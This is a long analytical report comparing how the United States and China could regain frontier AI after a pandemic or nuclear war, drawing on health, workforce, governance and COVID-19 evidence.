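Montoya and colleagues report that in 2021 Americans lost many more years of healthy life per person to illness and early death than Chinese people did, although the United States spends far more on health. The comparison probably exaggerates China's advantage, because COVID-19 hit the United States hard that year and China only mildly. Health care is also poor in the Chinese countryside, which national averages don't show, and nearly half of Chinese men smoke, which would be dangerous in a pandemic that attacked the lungs.

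Many older people in both countries depend on regular treatment. An estimated 73% of Americans aged 65 or older had at least two chronic conditions in 2016–19, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Global Older Adult Population Projected to Nearly Double by 2060* (2026). Around two million Americans have type 1 diabetes and would die within days or weeks without insulin, and more than half a million others depend on dialysis machines. Type 1 diabetes is much rarer in China, and a smaller share of people there are on dialysis. These patients would be among the first to die if supplies failed, but they are less than 1% of Americans, so their deaths would do little to change which country regains advanced AI first. Interrupted treatment for high blood pressure or heart disease would affect far more people, but more slowly.

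China's larger farm workforce would help most in Catastrophe C, but there is little historical evidence that rural skills alone protect people. In China's famine of 1959–61, which killed tens of millions, villagers died in much larger numbers than city dwellers because the state took their grain.

### Engineers, electricians and chip workers

The United States has roughly 800,000 electricians and just over 120,000 workers who build and repair power lines. An electrician's apprenticeship usually takes four or five years. China's State Grid alone employs more than a million people, though not all of them do technical work. Each country awarded around 40,000 doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics in 2018. China has since moved ahead, although Montoya and colleagues note that its universities vary in quality.

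More workers can't always make up for missing specialists. *What It Takes to Mobilize for War* (Harrison, 2026), a report on how countries expand their armed forces, lists scarce skills among the bottlenecks that money can't remove quickly. It quotes George Washington's 1783 warning that able engineers "cannot be raised in a day."

A factory's vulnerability depends on how many people know each job. Suppose that it has m essential jobs, that k people can do each one, and that each person dies with probability p. If the deaths are independent, the chance that at least one person survives for every job is

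P = (1 − pᵏ)ᵐ

In Catastrophe A, p is 0.1. If the factory has 100 essential jobs and only one person trained for each, it has almost no chance of keeping all its skills. With two people trained per job the chance is 37%, and with three it is 90%. Cross-training is therefore a cheap way to protect those skills in a pandemic. It helps much less in a nuclear war, because people who work in the same building are likely to die together.

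By industry estimates, about 345,000 people work in the American chip industry and over 600,000 in China's. Only a small fraction of them know how to run an advanced manufacturing process, and much of what they know is specific to one company or even one plant. In 2024, about half of the roughly 2,200 workers at TSMC's Arizona site had come from Taiwan. They might stay after a war, but the United States couldn't easily bring in more. China has relied on Taiwanese expertise too. Liang Mong-song, who led SMIC's work on advanced chips, used to work for TSMC.

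### Where the AI researchers are

The United States had 220,520 AI authors and inventors in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. That was more than four times as many as India, the next country in the data, but the data leave out China, so they don't show whether the United States or China has more. A frontier laboratory needs far fewer people. DeepSeek named about 200 authors on the technical report for its V3 model, which was close to the frontier when it came out in late 2024. Either country could lose most of its AI researchers and still have enough for one good team, if some of the survivors had trained large models before.

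A better comparison of elite researchers comes from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) revisited a sample of 675 researchers who had papers accepted there in 2019. That year, 59% worked at American institutions and 11% at Chinese ones. By the 2022 conference, the American share had fallen to 42% and the Chinese share had risen to 28%.

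Many of the AI researchers in the United States come from abroad. Of those at American institutions in 2019, 31% had earned their first degree in the United States, 27% in China, 11% in India and 11% in Europe. By 2022, the share with first degrees from China had reached 38%, slightly above the 37% with American ones, according to the EA Crux Project's *AI Talent Concentration*. Where someone went to college is only a rough guide to where they were born.

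Most AI researchers who came to the United States from China have stayed. Of the 100 researchers of Chinese origin at American institutions in the 2019 sample, 87 were still at American institutions six years later, ten had gone to work in China and three were elsewhere. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, the company behind Kimi K3. But fewer newcomers are replacing those who leave or retire. Stanford HAI found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had dropped 89% since 2017, including an 80% drop in the last year.

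In Catastrophe B, the United States might drive out its own specialists because it would be at war with the country where a large share of its best AI researchers grew up. During World War II the government interned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, yet it also relied on scientists from enemy countries to build the atomic bomb. In 1950 the government stripped the Chinese rocket scientist Qian Xuesen of his security clearance, and in 1955 it let him leave for China, where he went on to lead the missile program. Distrust has grown in recent years. In a 2021 survey that Sheehan and Zhuang cite, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the US government.

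### A few cities

The San Francisco Bay Area is the main center of American AI. According to SignalFire, an investment firm whose figures GeekWire reported, 35% of the country's AI engineers are in Silicon Valley, 23% in Seattle and 10% in New York. Companies within an hour of San Francisco held 91% of the value of the world's private AI companies at the start of 2026, according to *Unicorn Market Cap 2026* (Gil, 2026). That share is based on company valuations rather than staff numbers, and a few highly valued firms account for much of it.

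Stanford HAI's count of notable AI models released in 2025 gives a better idea of where frontier teams work. OpenAI released 19, Google 12, Anthropic seven, xAI five, Meta three and Nvidia two. All six have had their main offices in the Bay Area, although part of Google's AI team is in London. American organizations elsewhere released four. In China, organizations based in Hangzhou, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, released 16 and those in Beijing released 14, counting joint models more than once. Those in Shanghai and Shenzhen released three in total.

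A handful of attacks could kill many of either country's best AI researchers. The Bay Area's AI companies are spread out, though. A 250-kiloton warhead over downtown San Francisco could destroy the headquarters of OpenAI and Anthropic, but Google's campus is about 50 kilometers away. Seattle is a risky backup because it is only about 30 kilometers from a base for nuclear missile submarines.

Beijing is even more exposed because it is China's capital and many of its AI laboratories are in Haidian district, close to military command sites in the western hills. Hangzhou has no comparable command role and would be more likely to survive Catastrophe B. China has fewer warheads than the United States and might use them on bases, ports and Washington rather than the Bay Area. The United States would therefore probably keep more of its frontier researchers than China would in Catastrophe B, unless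 China deliberately targeted them. In Catastrophe C, both countries would probably lose most of the researchers who were at home or at work when the missiles arrived.

### Losing scientists or losing buildings

The Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from 1933, and within about a decade Allied bombers had destroyed many university buildings. In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) compared how these two losses affected the publications of physics, chemistry and mathematics departments at German and Austrian universities. Some departments lost many scientists and others none, and bomb damage also varied widely. Neither loss depended much on how a department's research had been going, so Waldinger could attribute later differences in publications to the losses.

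| | Short-run fall in output | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| Losing 10% of scientists | 0.2 standard deviations | The fall persisted |
| Losing 10% of buildings and equipment | 0.05 standard deviations | Output recovered |

A standard deviation measures how much departments normally differ from one another. If their output followed a bell curve, an average department that lost a tenth of its scientists would fall from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd, while one that lost a tenth of its buildings would fall only to about the 48th.

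At face value, this result means people matter more to a recovery than laboratories. It also shows how much research output the United States could lose by expelling its Chinese-born researchers. If they are 38% of its elite researchers and the effect grows in proportion, American output would fall by almost 0.8 standard deviations. That estimate extrapolates a long way from 1930s universities, but a fall in output is plausible.

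The study gives limited reassurance about losing equipment, because a mathematician in 1950 needed little more than a library and German universities could eventually buy new instruments. *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production* (Baruffaldi and Gaessler, 2026) examined about a hundred fires, floods and other accidents at modern laboratories in Europe and North America. It matched each of 244 laboratory heads who had lost equipment with a similar scientist elsewhere. Publications by the affected scientists fell by 16%, or 18% after weighting for impact, and had not recovered 20 years later.

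Losing things that scientists had made for their own research, such as genetic strains that one California laboratory had taken 14 years to develop, caused the lasting damage. When scientists lost only equipment they could buy, their output fell for two years at most. The two studies are compatible because a department can recover by hiring new people with new projects, even if some of its scientists never rebuild what they lost.

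AI chips are standard equipment, so a laboratory can replace them as long as someone is selling them. In Catastrophe A, replacing lost chips would be easier than replacing a team that knew how to train frontier models. In Catastrophes B and C, a chip shortage could last many years, so Waldinger's ranking might not hold. Training code and carefully prepared data are harder to replace than chips, but laboratories can protect them by keeping copies in several places.

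### Could AI replace the missing specialists?

An AI agent that writes code or does research, unlike a human specialist, can be copied as many times as the available chips allow. If computers and power survived, agents could do part of the work of dead specialists, such as rewriting lost software, planning experiments, translating foreign manuals and teaching inexperienced workers. One expert could then supervise work that used to need a whole team.

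How much this would speed up recovery depends on the work. If agents can do a share s of a job, and do it k times as fast as people, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ k)

Suppose AI agents work ten times as fast as people. If they can do 80% of the work of building an AI training system, the project goes about 3.6 times as fast. If they can do 20% of an electrician's work, such as reading diagrams and finding likely faults, repairs go only about 1.2 times as fast, because people still have to do the physical work.

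Chip plants fall somewhere in between. An AI agent could analyze measurements and suggest new machine settings, but it might lack details that companies never published or wrote down. It would also need working sensors, and it wouldn't shorten the time needed to try a new setting on a wafer. There seems to be no published test of whether agents could guide inexperienced staff through restarting an advanced fab. Mistakes would be harder to catch if the people who normally check the work were dead.

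The country with more working chips would get most of the benefit. In Catastrophe A, that is clearly the United States, which has seven times China's compute and nearly 30 times as much per person. China's larger workforce would matter less for software and research, though it would still help with physical repairs.

After a nuclear war, each country could start with a small cluster running an open-weight model. The strongest American models would be harder to recover. If all the employees who can authorize their use worked in San Francisco and died there, the weights could survive in a data center elsewhere, but nobody could unlock them.

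AI agents also can't help until people get the first computers running. That takes electricians, network engineers and data center technicians who can reach a surviving site, and most of the country's AI researchers would be of little use for it.

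## Central command and federal government in an emergency

Someone would have to send those electricians and technicians to the site and supply it with power and fuel that hospitals and farms also needed. China's government has much wider legal powers to do this than the US government. Whether those powers sped up China's recovery would depend on how well officials used them and which officials survived.

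### What each government can order

China's powers come mainly from the National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010, which the legislature revised in August 2026. The table's entries on Chinese labor, travel and economic controls follow the April draft, NPC Observer's *中华人民共和国国防动员法(修订草案)* (2026), so the final wording may differ.

| Power | China, after mobilization | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Put urgent orders first at a factory | Yes | Yes |
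| Assign civilians to emergency work | Men aged 18–60 and women aged 18–55, with exemptions | No general power |
| Take private property | Yes, except homes and necessities | Limited federal power, wider in many states |
| Control banking, food supply and trade | Yes | In part; general price and wage controls would need a new law |
| Restrict travel | Yes | Mainly state governors |

The draft lifts the age limits for people with special technical skills, so officials could call up a retired chip engineer. Datenna's *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026) reports that the final law also obliges companies in fields such as telecommunications, energy and construction to serve. Datenna sells data on Chinese companies, so it has a reason to stress the law's reach, but the draft contains a similar list.

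Formally, the standing committee of China's legislature decides on mobilization. If a direct threat leaves no time for that, the cabinet and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, can act first, according to the official text in 党建网's *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026). In practice, the Communist Party decides. The Polish research institute OSW concluded in *Nowelizacja Ustawy o mobilizacji obronnej ChRL* (2026) that the revised mobilization law strengthens President Xi Jinping's direct control and in effect removes state bodies from the decision.

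The party also has its own ways to influence companies. It chooses the heads of the largest state firms, which run the grid, the railways and the biggest banks, and it has branches inside many private ones. Many cities turned their civil air defense offices into mobilization offices around 2022 and 2023. In November 2026 one such office in Nanjing began explaining the new law to company managers, militia leaders and residents, according to 紫牛新闻's *国防动员人人有责 南京市鼓楼区开展专题解读* (2026).

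For natural disasters and epidemics, China relies mainly on its Emergency Response Law, which it revised in 2024. County governments respond first, and higher levels take over as an emergency grows. The law lets officials requisition property and forbids them to delay or falsify reports. Thorne (2024) told a US congressional commission in *China's National Defense Mobilization System* that the mobilization system can also help in these emergencies.

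The main American equivalent is the Defense Production Act of 1950. It allows the president to make companies accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The power does not cover employment contracts, so the president could make a factory build a data center's transformer before filling other orders, but could not use the act to make an electrician install it.

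The original act also included powers to requisition property, cap prices and wages, and settle labor disputes, but Congress let these expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Congress has renewed the rest at least 53 times, with lapses in 1990–91 and late 2025. Most of it was due to expire again on September 30, 2026, but Congress has apparently extended it, since the Department of Energy announced up to $150 million under the act on October 8 (*Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026). A separate law lets the president issue compulsory orders to factories during a war or when one is imminent (PolicyRisk's *Industrial mobilization*).

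State governments hold many of the other powers. Governors can close roads, order evacuations and, in many states, commandeer private property. They also command the National Guard, which has about 430,000 members, unless the president takes control of it. The Stafford Act of 1988 normally requires a governor to ask for federal disaster aid before the president sends it. The Supreme Court ruled in 1997 that the federal government can't order state officials to carry out federal programs, so Washington has to persuade or pay them.

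### Wenchuan and the strengths of central command

A central government can move people and materials from places that can spare them to places that need them. It can also accept losses that no local government would choose. In the second half of 1941, the Soviet Union moved more than 1,500 large factories out of the path of the German army, and many were making weapons again within months.

China showed some of the same ability after the Wenchuan earthquake in Sichuan in May 2008, which left about 87,000 people dead or missing. The government sent more than 100,000 soldiers. A landslide had dammed a river above the city of Mianyang and formed a lake, and officials evacuated more than 200,000 people while soldiers dug a channel to drain it.

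Beijing then told 19 provinces and large cities to rebuild one damaged area each and to spend at least 1% of their yearly revenue on it for three years. Shandong, with more than 90 million people, took on Beichuan, a county of about 160,000, and built a new county seat on safer ground. The government declared most of the reconstruction finished within about three years.

As with the ice storms earlier that year, the speed depended on help from undamaged provinces. In Catastrophe A, every province would have lost people but kept its factories, so Beijing could use the same method to share scarce engineers. In Catastrophe B, fewer provinces could help, and there would be far more to rebuild. In Catastrophe C, an order to help another province might mean taking food from people who were already hungry.

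Legal power over companies is also less useful if officials don't know what the companies have. China has about 70% of the world's capacity to make drones, yet researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology estimated that its drone industry could meet only 60% of wartime needs. Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis*, citing a Beijing defense think tank, attributes most of that shortfall to the difficulty of mobilizing civilian firms.

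### How bad news gets lost

Wenchuan also exposed a weakness. Thousands of children died when their schools collapsed, and many parents blamed shoddy construction. The government took about a year to publish a count of 5,335 students dead or missing. Police detained people who investigated the collapses. One of them, Tan Zuoren, had been compiling a list of the dead children. A court later sent him to prison for subversion, though the verdict cited his writing about the 1989 protests.

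Officials who depend on their superiors for promotion have a reason to exaggerate success. If each of n levels of government inflates a figure by a share e, the center receives

reported stock = actual stock × (1 + e)ⁿ

Suppose a village holds 100 tonnes of grain, and township, county, city and provincial officials each add 10% to the figure they pass on. The central government then receives a report of 146 tonnes. If it sets rations to make that amount last a year, the grain runs out in a little over eight months. Something similar happened just before the famine of 1959–61, when local officials competed to report record harvests.

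The revised mobilization law tries to deal with this by requiring companies and officials to provide accurate data on the resources they could supply, and by allowing mobilization offices to collect some data directly once mobilization begins. Two Chinese professors interviewed in *专家解读新修订的国防动员法* (佟, 2026) praised these surveys, along with new performance targets and readiness tests. The surveys should help, but the targets could make the problem worse by giving officials another reason to overstate their supplies.

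An American president can receive false reports too, but journalists, courts, companies and rival politicians are more likely to expose them in the United States than in China. That advantage would shrink if a catastrophe cut communications. After Hurricane Katrina, false rumors of mass murder in New Orleans made some rescuers hold back.

### Katrina and the strengths of many centers

Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast in August 2005, broke the levees and flooded about 80% of New Orleans. The official response was slow and confused. President Bush's staff asked Governor Kathleen Blanco to let the president take command of the National Guard troops in Louisiana, and she refused. They were still arguing about it several days after the storm, while people waited for buses out of the city.

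Organizations that could act without waiting for permission did much better. Coast Guard crews, whose commanders trusted them to make their own decisions, rescued or evacuated more than 33,000 people. Walmart sent truckloads of water and food. All 195,000 of Mississippi Power's customers lost electricity. With help from crews from many other states, the company took 12 days to reconnect everyone who could safely receive power. States lent one another more than 60,000 people through a mutual aid agreement.

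New Orleans rebuilt unevenly after Katrina. In early 2006 a planning commission suggested turning some low-lying neighborhoods into parks, but the idea was dropped after furious residents objected. People then rebuilt where they could, often on half-empty streets. The city's population fell from about 485,000 in 2000 to 384,000 in 2020. Chinese officials moved Beichuan's county seat with much less argument, but residents also had much less say. Katrina is an imperfect test of federalism because Mississippi and Louisiana had the same president but very different levees, and because many of those who left New Orleans found better jobs elsewhere.

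Both disasters suggest that a federal system is good at the first repairs but bad at large projects that leave some parties worse off. Regaining frontier AI would involve both. A utility and a data center owner could restart a small cluster on their own, but a national chip program would have to give one site equipment that several states wanted.

Lawsuits could slow such decisions. When President Truman seized the steel mills during the Korean War to prevent a strike, the Supreme Court made him return them within two months. Politics could also distort the decisions. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had funded projects that Republicans supported, including a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. Grabow argues in *The Defense Production Act* (2026) that presidents of both parties have used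 the act to subsidize favored industries. Grabow writes for the Cato Institute, which opposes most such intervention, but favoritism is a real risk when transformers or diesel are scarce. China has a similar problem, with well-connected provinces and companies getting more.

### Do democracies lose fewer people in disasters?

Democracies have a modest advantage in comparisons of many countries. The economist Matthew Kahn studied deaths from natural disasters in 73 countries between 1980 and 2002. Rich countries had as many disasters as poor ones but fewer deaths. Democracies and countries with better institutions also had fewer deaths. If authoritarian governments underreport deaths, the true gap between them and democracies is larger.

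This evidence applies only loosely to China. Philip Keefer, Eric Neumayer and Thomas Plümper found in a 2011 study of earthquakes that autocracies with well-organized ruling parties had fewer deaths than other autocracies, and few ruling parties are better organized than China's. The evidence is also about deaths, which depend mostly on building standards and warnings, so a country could have few deaths and still rebuild slowly.

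### How the United States mobilized for the Second World War

The United States can adopt central command when Congress and the public want it. In the Second World War, military spending reached 43% of GDP. The government stopped civilian car production, capped prices and rationed food and fuel. It also paid for most of the new factories and left companies to run them.

The synthetic rubber program is the closest parallel to rebuilding a chip industry. In early 1942 Japan cut off about 90% of the American supply of natural rubber. The government built plants and had rival companies share their patents. Output of general-purpose synthetic rubber rose from a few hundred tons in 1941 to about 70,000 tons a month by 1945.

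During World War II, U.S. officials took about three years to find a good way to share out scarce metals. At first they gave urgent orders priority ratings, but they issued so many top ratings that the ratings were no longer much use for deciding which orders to fill first. In 1943 they switched to giving each military or civilian agency a fixed amount of steel, copper and aluminum, and let the agencies, which were closer to the factories, divide it among their own suppliers. A recovering country could use the same method for transformers, diesel and AI chips.

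Harrison cautions that even this mobilization was far from smooth, despite two decades of planning, and that the country had much idle industry and fairly self-contained supply chains. In 1940 about 15% of American workers were unemployed, and no bombs fell on the mainland's factories during the war. The war is good evidence that a federal government can take charge of an undamaged economy, but it provides little evidence about whether one could do the same with a ruined economy.

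### Measuring readiness in a ruined country

Harrison's framework for mobilization readiness has four foundations: economic strength, workforce capacity, industrial capacity and political will. Harrison advises against combining them into one score because any of them can become the bottleneck. This reasoning also suits a recovery well.

The economic part does not, because it assumes that a country has a large surplus to divert. Harrison puts the historical ceiling on military spending at roughly 35–45% of GDP. Suppose a country produces 100 units and its people need 60, leaving 40 for mobilization. If a catastrophe kills a tenth of the people and cuts output by 40%, output falls to 60 and needs fall to 54. The surplus that the government could spend on power stations or data centers then shrinks from 40 units to 6, a fall of 85%.

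Several of the suggested indicators would also become meaningless. Government debt and bond yields matter when lenders and markets exist, but after a nuclear war the important financial question would be whether farmers accepted the currency. The framework also assumes that ministries can count stocks and send orders. Harrison acknowledges that Cold War planners considered mobilization relevant only if the country survived the first nuclear exchange.

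Political will would matter at least as much as in an ordinary war. Harrison cites research showing that people accept steep sacrifices when their country's existence is threatened, but warns that they resist when the burden seems unfair. A government that gave electricity to a data center while families had none would have to convince them that the AI was helping to restore food, medicine or power. A Chinese government could overrule objections more easily, but it would still need workers to show up for work and farmers to sell their food.

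### If the capital is destroyed

The national government that survives in each reference catastrophe might still have lost its leaders, its offices and contact with much of the country.

The United States has a clear order of presidential succession: the vice president, the speaker of the House, the president pro tempore of the Senate and then the 15 Cabinet secretaries. All 18 normally work in Washington, so one Cabinet member stays away when the others gather for the State of the Union address. The government also has bunkers in Virginia and Pennsylvania and aircraft fitted out as command posts. Congress would be harder to replace because only voters can fill empty House seats, although most governors can appoint senators.

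Every US state has an elected government with its own taxes, police, courts and line of succession. A surviving governor could legally reopen roads, distribute grain and use the National Guard to protect a power station without instructions from Washington.

China's constitution has a line of succession for the presidency, but the office itself has little power. Xi's power comes from leading the party and chairing the Central Military Commission, and neither post has an automatic successor. By late January 2026, investigations of senior generals had left the seven-seat commission with only Xi and one other active member. If Xi died in an attack, several people could claim to be in charge.

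Chinese law also sends many decisions to Beijing. The *Martial Law of the People's Republic of China* (CECC, 1996) requires the cabinet to decide on martial law even in part of a province. Under the mobilization law, the next government above both places decides on evacuations between them, so the central government decides on evacuations between provinces. The April draft of that law required approval from the cabinet and the military commission to release strategic supplies during mobilization, but the final text also lets bodies they authorize approve releases. If Beijing delegated that power before an attack, provinces could release supplies on their own.

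The danger of paralysis is probably smaller than the written rules suggest. Local governments do about 85% of China's public spending and run much of its daily administration. The mobilization law requires them to rescue survivors and restore production after an attack, and it doesn't mention waiting for an order. If people were hungry, a provincial party secretary with a full granary would probably open it without waiting for one.

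Disputes between provinces and military commanders would be harder to settle. In *The 2024 Carlisle Conference on the PLA* (Arostegui, 2026), a US Army War College volume, Joel Wuthnow describes four scenarios for China's high command in a long war, which differ in the scale of the fighting and how much the center delegates. They include an overwhelmed center and regional commands at odds with each other.

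China would therefore have an advantage in organizing recovery if its leadership survived and received honest reports, as it might in Catastrophe A. In Catastrophe B, the United States would probably have the advantage, because its governors have clearer authority to act alone and its larger arsenal could do more damage to China's command. However, the United States might spare some Chinese leaders because it would need someone able to order a ceasefire.

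### Could either country break apart?

The Office of Technology Assessment warned that a large nuclear attack could split the United States into regions, and the same could happen in China. A region is more likely to break away if it can feed itself, has armed forces that obey it and gets nothing from the national government.

Several American states would meet all three conditions in Catastrophe C. Iowa or Nebraska, for example, would have grain that coastal states needed, Guard units recruited locally, and a governor who could claim to answer legally only to a federal government that was out of contact. The Constitution largely bars states from blocking trade with one another, but someone would have to enforce that rule. A governor could cause harm without declaring independence, just by banning grain shipments.

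There are strong reasons to expect China to hold together, but they depend on people still obeying the party's central leadership. Provinces have no troops of their own. The party appoints their leaders, often from elsewhere, and rotates them to keep them from building local power bases. More than 90% of the population is Han Chinese. But after President Yuan Shikai died in 1916, generals divided the country and fought over it for about twelve years. Xinjiang and Tibet would be the most likely to try to secede, and Xinjiang has much of China's coal, oil and gas.

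A lasting break-up of either country is unlikely in Catastrophe A. It is possible but improbable in Catastrophe B, because each country would have large undamaged regions and a foreign enemy to unite against. In Catastrophe C it is a serious danger in both countries. The United States seems more likely to drift into a loose league of states that still trade with each other, while China seems more likely either to stay united or to fight over who rules it.

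Either kind of division would do the least harm to running existing models, which one region could do alone with a few dozen chips and a generator. Training a new frontier model would take a region with a large surviving cluster and steady power. Texas might manage it because it has its own grid and gas. Chip production would suffer most, since a single hostile border between regions could stop it in either country. American production would depend on plants in at least four states, from Arizona to Virginia. China's main producers are similarly scattered, with advanced fabs in Shanghai, memory in Anhui and packaging in Jiangsu.

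## What COVID-19 showed about each country

COVID-19 is the closest recent event to a shared catastrophe because it hit every part of China and the United States, while earthquakes and hurricanes hit one region at a time. It was much milder than Catastrophe A, which kills 100 in every 1,000 people. COVID-19 killed about 4 in every 1,000 Americans and probably around 1 in every 1,000 Chinese people.

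### The first weeks

Doctors in Wuhan began seeing an unusual pneumonia in December 2019. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, the Chinese government had built a reporting system that let hospitals alert Beijing directly, so that local officials couldn't hide an outbreak. Officials in Wuhan got around the system by telling hospitals to clear reports with them first. After the eye doctor Li Wenliang warned colleagues about the disease, police made him sign a statement in early January that he had spread false rumors, and he died of the disease in February.

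China's national government confirmed on January 20 that the virus spread between people, and closed off Wuhan on January 23. By then about five million people had left the city, according to its mayor. Lai and colleagues at the University of Southampton estimated that China would have had 66% fewer cases by the end of February if it had acted a week earlier, and 95% fewer if it had acted three weeks earlier. Wuhan's officials had much the same reason to hide bad news as the officials who overstated harvests before the famine of 1959–61.

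The United States had several weeks' warning and wasted most of it. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main federal public health agency, designed its own test and sent it to state laboratories in early February, but many of them found that it gave unreliable results. Until February 29, federal rules kept most hospitals and universities from using their own tests without approval. By then the United States had tested only hundreds of people, while South Korea had tested tens of thousands. Flu researchers in Seattle tested some of their samples without permission and found that the virus was already spreading there, but officials told them to stop testing.

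A federal system can have a single point of failure too. One agency's faulty test delayed testing in every state, and the Seattle team found the outbreak only by ignoring the rules.

### Closing factories and reopening them

An epidemic shrinks when each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. If each would normally infect R others, a government has to prevent more than this share of infections:

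1 − 1/R

Each person infected with the original virus passed it to about three others on average, so a country had to prevent about two-thirds of transmissions to stop cases from growing. China did this by closing off most of Hubei, a province of nearly 60 million people, isolating patients away from their families and tracking travelers with phone apps. By late March 2020 it was reporting almost no local infections. American governors issued stay-at-home orders at different times, and most began lifting them by May, when the virus was still spreading widely.

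China's industrial output fell 25% in February 2020 and rose 32% in March, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Industrial Production Operation in March 2020*. Including a small drop in January, these changes left March's output about 4% below December's. The bureau's *Industrial Production Operation in April 2020* reported that April's output was 3.9% higher than a year earlier.

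American industrial output fell by 11.2% in April 2020, the largest monthly drop in the index's 101-year history, according to the Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* (2020). *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* (2021) shows that output was still 2.7% below its February 2020 level a year later. It did not pass its earlier level until August 2021, according to Axios' *Milestone* (2021).

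The American GDP figures in the table come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *NEA AU24 Summary of Results* (2024). The Chinese figure for 2020 comes from the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Announcement of the National Bureau of statistics on the Final Verification* (2021), and the later figures come from the same series.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Largest monthly fall in industrial output | 25% (February 2020) | 11% (April 2020) |
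| Industrial output recovered | April 2020, compared with a year earlier | August 2021, compared with February 2020 |
| GDP in 2020 | +2.2% | −2.2% |
| GDP in 2021 | +8.4% | +6.1% |
| GDP in 2022 | +3.0% | +2.5% |

The two measures of industrial recovery differ slightly, but that could account for only a month or two of the 16-month gap.

Chinese officials also published the share of firms that had reopened, which is a weaker measure of production. By March 28, 98.6% of large industrial firms had restarted and 89.9% of their employees were back, according to Yicai Global's *More Than 98 pct of China's Major Industrial Firms Resume Work* (2020). Only 76% of smaller firms had restarted, according to CGTN's *98.6% of major industrial companies in China resume operations* (2020). At the end of February, 94.5% of Shanghai's large industrial firms had reopened but were using only 66% of their capacity,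 according to *The resumption of work and production is in progress* (2020), from the city's industry commission, SHEITC. The Chinese magazine Caixin reported that some factories ran machines empty to meet local targets for electricity use. Still, the recovery in output was real, since other countries' customs records soon showed a surge in Chinese goods.

The pandemic hardly reduced output in some industries. In the first quarter of 2020, China made 45% fewer cars and 29% fewer metal-cutting machine tools than a year earlier, but 1% more crude steel and 16% more chips. In the United States, output of vehicles and parts fell by more than 70% in April, while electricity and gas utilities' output fell by 0.9%. Blast furnaces, chip fabs and power stations run around the clock with relatively few workers, who can keep apart more easily than people on an assembly line. The memory maker YMTC kept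 its fab in Wuhan running throughout the lockdown, with the government's permission. This is encouraging for AI in Catastrophe A, because chips and electricity come from industries that are among the easiest to keep running in a pandemic.

The GDP figures make China's recovery look better than it was, because its economy normally grows faster. In 2019 China grew by 6.0% and the United States by 2.6%. If both had continued at those rates, each economy would have been about 1.4% larger in 2021 than it was. By 2022 the shortfall was about 1.5% in the United States and about 4% in China. Some of China's shortfall had causes other than the pandemic, such as a property slump that began in 2021.

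China's factories therefore recovered much sooner, but its economy as a whole did no better by this measure. The US government gave households and companies trillions of dollars, and Americans stuck at home spent some of the money on Chinese laptops and furniture. China's exports grew by about 30% in 2021. After a worse disaster, China might reopen its factories just as quickly but have far fewer foreign customers.

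### Two vaccine programs

Operation Warp Speed, which began in May 2020, was a partnership between the US health and defense departments to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. Companies normally test a vaccine before they build the capacity to make it, because most candidates fail. The government took on much of the risk of building earlier by ordering hundreds of millions of doses in advance. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) found that the program chose candidates that used different technologies and that companies began large-scale production before their trials ended.

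If each of n candidates has a chance p of working, and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each vaccine candidate had a one-in-three chance of working, backing six would give a 91% chance that at least one worked. Vaccines of the same type tend to fail together, so the program chose two from each of three types. Four of the six eventually received US authorization.

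Americans began receiving the Pfizer vaccine in December 2020, eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. Pfizer developed it with the German company BioNTech, largely without Warp Speed money but with an advance American order worth almost $2 billion. The government helped pay for Moderna's vaccine from the start. Both vaccines used messenger RNA (mRNA), which instructs the body's cells to make a harmless piece of the virus, and both prevented about 95% of symptomatic cases in trials. Estimates of Warp Speed's cost through 2020 range from about $12 billion to $18 billion, depending on what they include, compared with trillions for economic relief.

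The US government had hoped to give 20 million people a first vaccine dose by the end of 2020, but reached only about 3 million. By April 2021, states and pharmacies were giving 3 million doses a day. Many Americans then refused the vaccine. The health policy organization KFF estimated that vaccination could have prevented about 234,000 deaths between June 2021 and March 2022.

China was about as fast as the United States. It approved its first vaccine for general use in December 2020, and a billion people had received two doses by September 2021, according to *Excess mortality in Mainland China after the end of the Zero COVID* (Fung, Liang and colleagues, 2026). But its main vaccines were less effective than mRNA vaccines. They used an older method, in which factories grow the virus and then inactivate it with chemicals. Two doses of Sinovac's vaccine reduced the risk of death by an estimated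 55% among people aged 80 or older, and inactivated vaccines worked less well against the Omicron variant. The government never approved foreign mRNA vaccines for its own citizens on the mainland, although BioNTech had a Chinese partner ready to sell one.

China could have protected its old people with the vaccines it had. Data from Hong Kong showed that three doses of Sinovac's vaccine protected very well against severe disease. But in November 2022 only about 40% of mainlanders over 80 had received a third dose. Officials had vaccinated workers first, and because almost no virus was circulating, many old people thought the vaccine was riskier than the disease.

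### The end of zero-COVID

China's policy of stamping out every outbreak, called zero-COVID, worked well against the original virus. Omicron was much harder to stop because its R, the average number of people each case would infect without controls, was around 9. To contain it, China had to prevent nearly 90% of infections, compared with two-thirds for the original virus.

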